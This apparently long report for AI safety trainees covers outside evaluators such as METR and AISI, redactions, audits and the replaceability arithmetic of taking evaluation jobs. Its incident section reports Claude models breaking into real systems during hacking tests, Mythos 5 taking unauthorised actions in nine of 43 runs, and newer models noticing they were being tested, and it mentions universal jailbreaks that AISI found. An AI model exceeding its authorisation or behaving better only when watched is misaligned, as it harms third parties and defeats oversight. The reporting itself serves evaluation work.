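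METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

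Reasonable changes to the analysis moved that figure from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It guessed, without measuring it, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

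Only someone with access to Anthropic's private report could have noticed how it differed from the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, the company gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

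#### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

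The stated reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence matters most. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

One response is to give the full evidence to someone with public authority. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all and praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but he also suggests Congress subpoena the company. A committee with technical staff could then check METR's interpretation without publishing anything useful to competitors.

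#### What Anthropic did next

On 10 November, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its safety policy applies the threshold if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it wasn't relying on observations of current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had crossed the threshold.

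The order of events doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had its own data throughout, and when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Its lawyers may also have wanted the filing to cover the issue before the company sold shares. An internal document showing that managers held a different view before reading METR's draft would be much better evidence that METR influenced them.

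METR changed what the public knew. Until November, outsiders had Anthropic's assurance that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR then gave them an independent estimate, a range of uncertainty and a list of subjects on which evidence was missing. This partly answers Gyges, who argued in September that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR published conclusions that went further than the company's own, but Anthropic could still end the access that made them possible.

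### Employees who talk to evaluators

Even an embedded evaluator depends on staff willing to explain what the documents mean and where the problems are. A dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of how safe it is for staff to do this.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

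OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers disclosed something they should have kept confidential or the company punished them for legitimate cooperation. Both could be partly true if OpenAI hadn't made clear what its staff were allowed to share.

The dispute could affect evaluators whichever account is right. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure of the rules may answer only an evaluator's questions and not mention a problem the evaluator didn't know to ask about. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. For these agreements to work, OpenAI would need to give staff written permission to discuss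 specified subjects and let them report concerns to evaluators without a manager present.

### Auditors by 31 December

The six companies in the White House's voluntary accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026.

According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. In November ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies kept to the accord.

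The commitment may also change little at companies that already work with evaluators. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". It already uses METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and Accenture (a consulting company), and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. If existing partners count, Anthropic could meet the deadline without hiring anyone new. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so an audit there might examine different things.

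An auditor could still have more influence than an evaluator who tests one model before release. Annual audits would show whether a company had fixed last year's problems, and a refusal to sign off could worry investors and customers. The auditor's influence would depend on terms that nobody has published. The company would have to give the auditor enough access, accept publication of the auditor's opinion, and be unable to quietly dismiss the auditor if that opinion was unfavorable.

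For trainees, much depends on whom the companies hire. METR and other specialist organisations recruit people who know how to test models, while a large consultancy may give the work to its existing staff. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### When outside work has changed something

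The clearest documented effect of an outside review on a developer was almost accidental. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three in which it had broken into real systems. The AI agent running the search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

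Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. That review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The need to hand over a complete set of records had exposed a gap before METR tested anything.

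During 2025, AISI researchers also tried to get round the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic use to stop people making biological weapons. They found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Beaumont says AISI's collaboration with developers drove "concrete mitigations". Finding specific weaknesses is the most direct way an evaluator can make a model safer, because the company can repair them and AISI can try again. But Beaumont directs AISI, and his review doesn't list which weaknesses the companies fixed or how well the repairs held.

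Anthropic also changed its practices after the hacking incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, describes improvements made over the previous month. The company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It discussed AISI's July incident alongside the three it had found itself, so AISI's finding may have contributed to the changes, but it is impossible to say how much.

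The follow-up helped both organisations understand the problem better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with that model. AISI replayed the situation and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

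None of these cases shows an outside evaluator delaying a release. In April, Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos, and the US government later forced the company to disable a public version, but neither decision is known to have resulted from an outsider's test. Outside evaluators' documented influence is mostly on repairs, the search for past incidents and what companies admit in public. These benefits are real but smaller than what some supporters of evaluation have in mind, which is the power to stop a dangerous model.

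### What evidence would show influence

The Belfer Center's count misses fixes that developers don't publicize, and a developer may thank an evaluator without having changed anything. A record that starts before the test would be far more informative. The developer would write down its planned release date, the safeguards it intended to use and the weaknesses it already knew about. The evaluator would then record each finding and the date the developer received it, and the developer would record its response.

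Suppose AISI reported 20 jailbreaks in an unreleased model, but the developer's log already listed 12 of them as found by its own team and under repair. If the company repaired five of the other eight before release, and four of those repairs held up in AISI's second test, the evaluation would have led to working fixes for four weaknesses the developer hadn't known about. Counting all 20 would greatly overstate AISI's influence on the release. Even four might be too high, because the company could have found some of them itself a week later.

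Showing that a finding delayed a release requires similar evidence. If a developer planned to release a model on 1 March, received a serious finding on 20 February and released the model on 1 April, the finding might have caused the delay, but so might a shortage of computing power or a rival's announcement. Minutes from the meeting where the developer changed the date would help to show which it was. An embedded evaluator could read them and confirm the reason without publishing the rest.

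Governments could keep comparable records. The US centre could publish how many findings it sent to the White House, how many led to a decision and how long each took, while keeping the findings secret. AISI could report which of its recommendations ministers or developers rejected, because readers can't work out its success rate from successes alone.

Until such records exist, a trainee can ask for the same information at interview. An employer should be able to describe one finding from the past year, who received it, what the recipient had planned to do before seeing it and what they did afterwards. Some details may be confidential, but if nobody on the team can give even an anonymised example, the post will probably offer good research experience and much less influence.

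## How much difference one more person makes

An evaluator or a government institute can have influence and still gain little from hiring a particular trainee, because someone almost as good might have taken the job instead. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) describes Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week at a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity hires someone who saves nine, so her taking it saves one additional life a week.

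### The calculation

MacAskill's example leaves out what Sophie and her replacement would each do if the other got the job. A fuller version is:

Net effect = value of the post × (own performance − next candidate's performance) + value of what the next candidate does instead − value of one's own best alternative

Performance runs from 0, when nobody does the job, to 1, when someone does it as well as possible. Suppose a post is worth 100 units of good a year. A trainee would perform at 0.7 and could do 8 units of good elsewhere. The next candidate would perform at 0.6 and, if the trainee took the post, would do other work worth 5. The trainee's net effect is then:

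100 × (0.7 − 0.6) + 5 − 8 = 7

If the post would otherwise stay empty, there is no next candidate to outperform or to free for other work:

100 × 0.7 − 8 = 62

The numbers are invented, but most plausible numbers would also give a large gap between the results, so the answer depends mainly on whether posts would otherwise go unfilled. If the post has a 10% chance of staying empty, the expected effect is 12.5, and that small chance accounts for nearly half of it. If the next candidate is as good as the trainee, taking a post that someone else would fill does slightly more harm than good (−3), but a 5% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty is enough to offset that.

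An empty post helps only a trainee who can do the job. A trainee who would perform at 0.1 in a post nobody else wants has a net effect of 2.

### Whether the post would stay empty

80,000 Hours relied on the replaceability argument in its early years and later apologised for how it had presented the argument. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* argues that skilled posts often stay empty when the first choice declines. In the article, 80,000 Hours also worries that the simple version of the argument had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

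Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who meets their standard, so a new recruit takes nobody's place. Paul Christiano replied that such a firm still has to decide where to set the standard, and may gradually raise it if more good people apply, turning away someone it would once have hired.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* estimates that one more person willing to do a kind of work adds between zero and one jobs. The figure is close to zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as for trainee barristers in Britain, and close to one where employers hire anyone who meets their standard. In an ordinary market, an extra applicant lowers wages slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some other workers leave. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to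 wages, the extra person adds half a job.

The hiring managers MATS interviewed described conditions at both ends of this range. A trainee who needs little supervision might add almost a whole person to a team that has money to hire but can't find such people. Where managers can't get approval for more staff, anyone they hire takes a place that someone else could have had. A shortage of supervisors has the same effect among trainees who need close supervision, because it limits how many a team can take.

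### How good the next candidate is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of applicants to estimate how much better the best candidate is than the runner-up. When ability followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grew. When ability was spread more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap kept growing, because a larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional. 80,000 Hours suspects that research is more like the second case but is very unsure.

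The gap between the last person hired and the next-best applicant is much smaller when an employer hires several people at once. In the income-like simulation, the tenth and eleventh applicants differed by only a twentieth as much as the top two. A trainee who gets the last of ten evaluation posts is therefore probably easy to replace.

Employers also misjudge applicants, so the true gap tends to be smaller than the one they see. MATS's application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, a correlation of about 0.28 to 0.58. If an employer's assessments were no more accurate and ability followed a bell curve, an apparent gap of 0.3 standard deviations would be a true gap of 0.08 to 0.17 on average. Work tests may predict performance better than application forms. But in the example, overestimating the trainee's performance by 0.05 would account for 5 of the 7 units.

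In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Benjamin Todd argues that taking a job frees the runner-up to do something else useful, if the runner-up also cares about the problem. Arden Koehler objects that this is worth much less when the field has few other good openings.

Koehler's objection probably applies to AI safety now, but a shortage of openings also makes the trainee's own alternatives worse. If the runner-up is another MATS graduate with the same options, the last two terms of the formula cancel, leaving only the difference in performance. If the runner-up would go back to a software job that does no particular good, the trainee's net effect in the example falls from 7 to 2.

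*Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* applies the same reasoning to employers. When an organisation hires someone who would do a lot of good anywhere, it adds only the difference between the good they do there and the good they would have done elsewhere. An evaluation organisation choosing between two equally good candidates should therefore prefer the one who would otherwise leave the field.

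Trainees can also take replaceability too far by looking for jobs that nobody else would do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that people who share an aim should instead divide jobs among themselves by comparative advantage.

### What this means for the four kinds of work

In evaluation, the next candidate for a junior post is likely to be another trainee, because so many trainees study the subject. The net effect will usually be closer to 7 than to 62. A trainee with several years of software engineering experience may be an exception, because employers want both research skill and reliable code.

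The security jobs most likely to stay empty are often ones a trainee can't do. An AI developer may struggle to find someone who has investigated attacks by hostile states, but a MATS graduate couldn't fill that job. If a trainee doesn't take a more ordinary infrastructure job, it may go to an experienced engineer who would do it better. Trainees are probably hardest to replace in work on poisoned data or AI control, where security engineers would have to learn to run machine-learning experiments.

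Compute governance is a small field, so unusual combinations of skills matter more. The leaders who answered Barnes's survey also found it hard to hire people who speak Mandarin. A trainee who can estimate training runs and read Chinese might have no close substitute at a think tank that studies Chinese AI, while one with neither policy experience nor a relevant language would be much easier to replace.

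The difference one more person makes varies most in government posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI wanted to recruit some of the most sought-after people in AI, so it approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring in Britain. They devised a special process, and Jade Leung told the commission that it had let AISI "compete successfully" for these people. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* lists other obstacles to government hiring, including rigid promotion rules, slow security clearance and standard interview panels that can overlook specialist skills.

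These difficulties mostly concern senior specialists, so they are weak evidence that junior posts go unfilled. The number of posts may limit hiring more than the number of applicants does. An advert for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* closed on 30 September 2026, and two months later AISI had no open technical roles. The US centre's small budget also limits how many people it can employ.

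Congressional fellowships have limited places, so a trainee who wins one usually displaces another applicant, but the trainee may use the place differently. Todd gives the example of journalists, who can write about important subjects that another reporter would have ignored. Similarly, a trainee in a Senate office could spend their free hours on a bill about testing AI, while the runner-up might have spent them on broadband policy.

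A trainee can ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests. If it would call the next person on the list, hiring the trainee would probably make little difference. The trainee has a better reason to accept if the employer says it would cancel the project, though it may exaggerate to attract a candidate.

### Supervision and growth

The formula leaves out the time a new recruit takes from colleagues. If a supervisor does work worth 200 units a year and spends 10% of their time on the recruit, we lose 20 units of the supervisor's work. Filling an otherwise empty post is then worth 42 units instead of 62.

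When someone else would have filled the post, only the difference between the supervision the trainee needs and what that person would have needed counts. If the runner-up would have taken 5% of the supervisor's time, the trainee's extra supervision subtracts 10 units, which turns a gain of 7 into a loss of 3. Trainees competing with experienced people therefore have reason to worry about supervision, even if they would do the work slightly better.

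A new recruit can also help an organisation grow. Todd expects each extra person to add more than the last while an organisation is small, because staff can specialise, and less once it is large. A trainee who learns to manage others could have a bigger effect than through their own work alone. By the same calculation, supervising two juniors would add 84 units a year if their posts would otherwise stay empty and nobody else could have supervised them.

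This benefit is uncertain and comes late, whereas new recruits take up supervisors' time from the first day. In 2020 Todd described a shortage of managers and of organisations able to train newcomers. Five years later MATS's interviewees described much the same problem, so junior recruits can't have become supervisors quickly enough to solve it.

### What MATS alumni said in 2024

Programmes have tried to measure their own effect by asking alumni what would have happened without them. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds, the last of which was in summer 2023, and received 72 replies (a 46% response rate). Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

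Asked what they would have published if they had never joined the programme, 78% answered that their work would "possibly" or "probably" not have appeared. A tenth thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% put the gain at one to six months. The most common publication was a post on the website LessWrong. One respondent credited MATS with the existence of Apollo Research.

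On jobs, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise. Only 8% thought it hadn't helped them progress in hiring rounds.

These answers can't establish how much difference MATS made. Respondents who answered "possibly" could have had almost any degree of doubt, and nobody can observe the careers alumni would have had without the programme. Some alumni may overestimate its effect out of gratitude, while others may forget how much a mentor helped them. Respondents also couldn't know who would have taken their place, and the next applicant might have published just as much.

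Missing replies add further uncertainty. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't answer. The true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it. The survey also covers people who trained before the number of fellows grew so much, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of someone graduating in 2026.

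### Whether the job leads back to research

A post with a small effect this year could still be worth taking for the career capital. 80,000 Hours now considers career capital, personal fit and the importance of an organisation's work more useful guides than replaceability, partly because they are easier to judge.

Evaluation seems to offer the clearest route back. The managers MATS interviewed said frontier developers can consider outsiders for safety research if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models. They also wanted technical staff who can navigate large codebases and coordinate with other teams. An evaluator who maintains shared software would practise both, as would many security engineers.

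The managers found research taste the hardest quality to develop. It is the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do next without constant guidance. A person who spends two years running other people's tests to a deadline may not develop much of it. Someone who designs new evaluations, or works on Bloom's team at AISI, has a better chance. A year in a government agency might help a trainee more with later governance jobs than with alignment research.

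A few people are known to have moved between these fields. Jay Bailey left evaluation work at AISI and now wants to return to technical safety work, but that doesn't mean he has found a research post. AISI's senior staff include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. Both moved towards government, and their reputations would make it easier to move back. A junior evaluator therefore can't infer from their careers how an alignment team would view two years at AISI.

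Some trainees may also miss out on engineering skills by staying close to research. One respondent to the 2024 survey had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer there, because the technical problems were harder. An engineering post in evaluation or security could help someone like this catch up while keeping research open as an option.

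Following evaluators, security staff and government fellows for five years would show how many return to research, provided the study separated people who applied for research posts from those who did not.

### A study of narrow decisions

Clay reports in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that several fellowship leaders want to know how much difference their programmes make. A programme could estimate this by following the last applicants it accepted and the first it rejected. These two groups should be similar at the start, so comparing them later would give a better estimate of the programme's effect than comparing fellows with all rejected applicants.

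The applicants mentors chose wouldn't be identical to those they turned down, because mentors had some reason for their preference. To solve that problem, a mentor who couldn't choose between two applicants for a place would draw lots, and MATS would follow both people for three years. If mentors filled 25 of the 120 places this way in each round, four rounds would produce two groups of 100.

Suppose that after three years, 70 of the 100 accepted applicants worked in AI safety, compared with 50 of the 100 rejected ones. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 33. That is precise enough to show that the programme helped, but not to tell a modest effect from a very large one. Missing replies would widen the uncertainty, so MATS should get everyone's permission at the start to check public career records.

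Many rejected applicants would join another fellowship. The study would still be useful, because a funder deciding whether to expand MATS needs to know how much it adds to what is already available. But the study would need to record which other programmes they joined, since a small difference between the groups might only mean that Astra or SPAR had taught the rejected applicants equally well.

The comparison would also miss displacement. If an accepted fellow gets a job at METR that the rejected applicant would otherwise have won, the study counts one more success for MATS, but METR has the same number of staff. Employers would have to provide the data to measure this. Before making an offer, they would record the scores of the first choice and the runner-up, and whether they would hire the runner-up, advertise again or leave the post empty if the first choice were unavailable. A year later,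 they would ask what the runner-up was doing.

The most informative cases would be those where the first-choice candidate declined. Suppose this happened with ten junior posts, and three were still empty six months later. The best estimate of the chance that a post stays empty would be 30%, but the 95% interval would be about 7% to 65%. With the values in the original example, the expected effect of taking such a post could be from about 11 to 43. Employers would need to pool many more cases, and report evaluation, security, chip governance and government posts separately, before a trainee could use the results to choose between these types of post.
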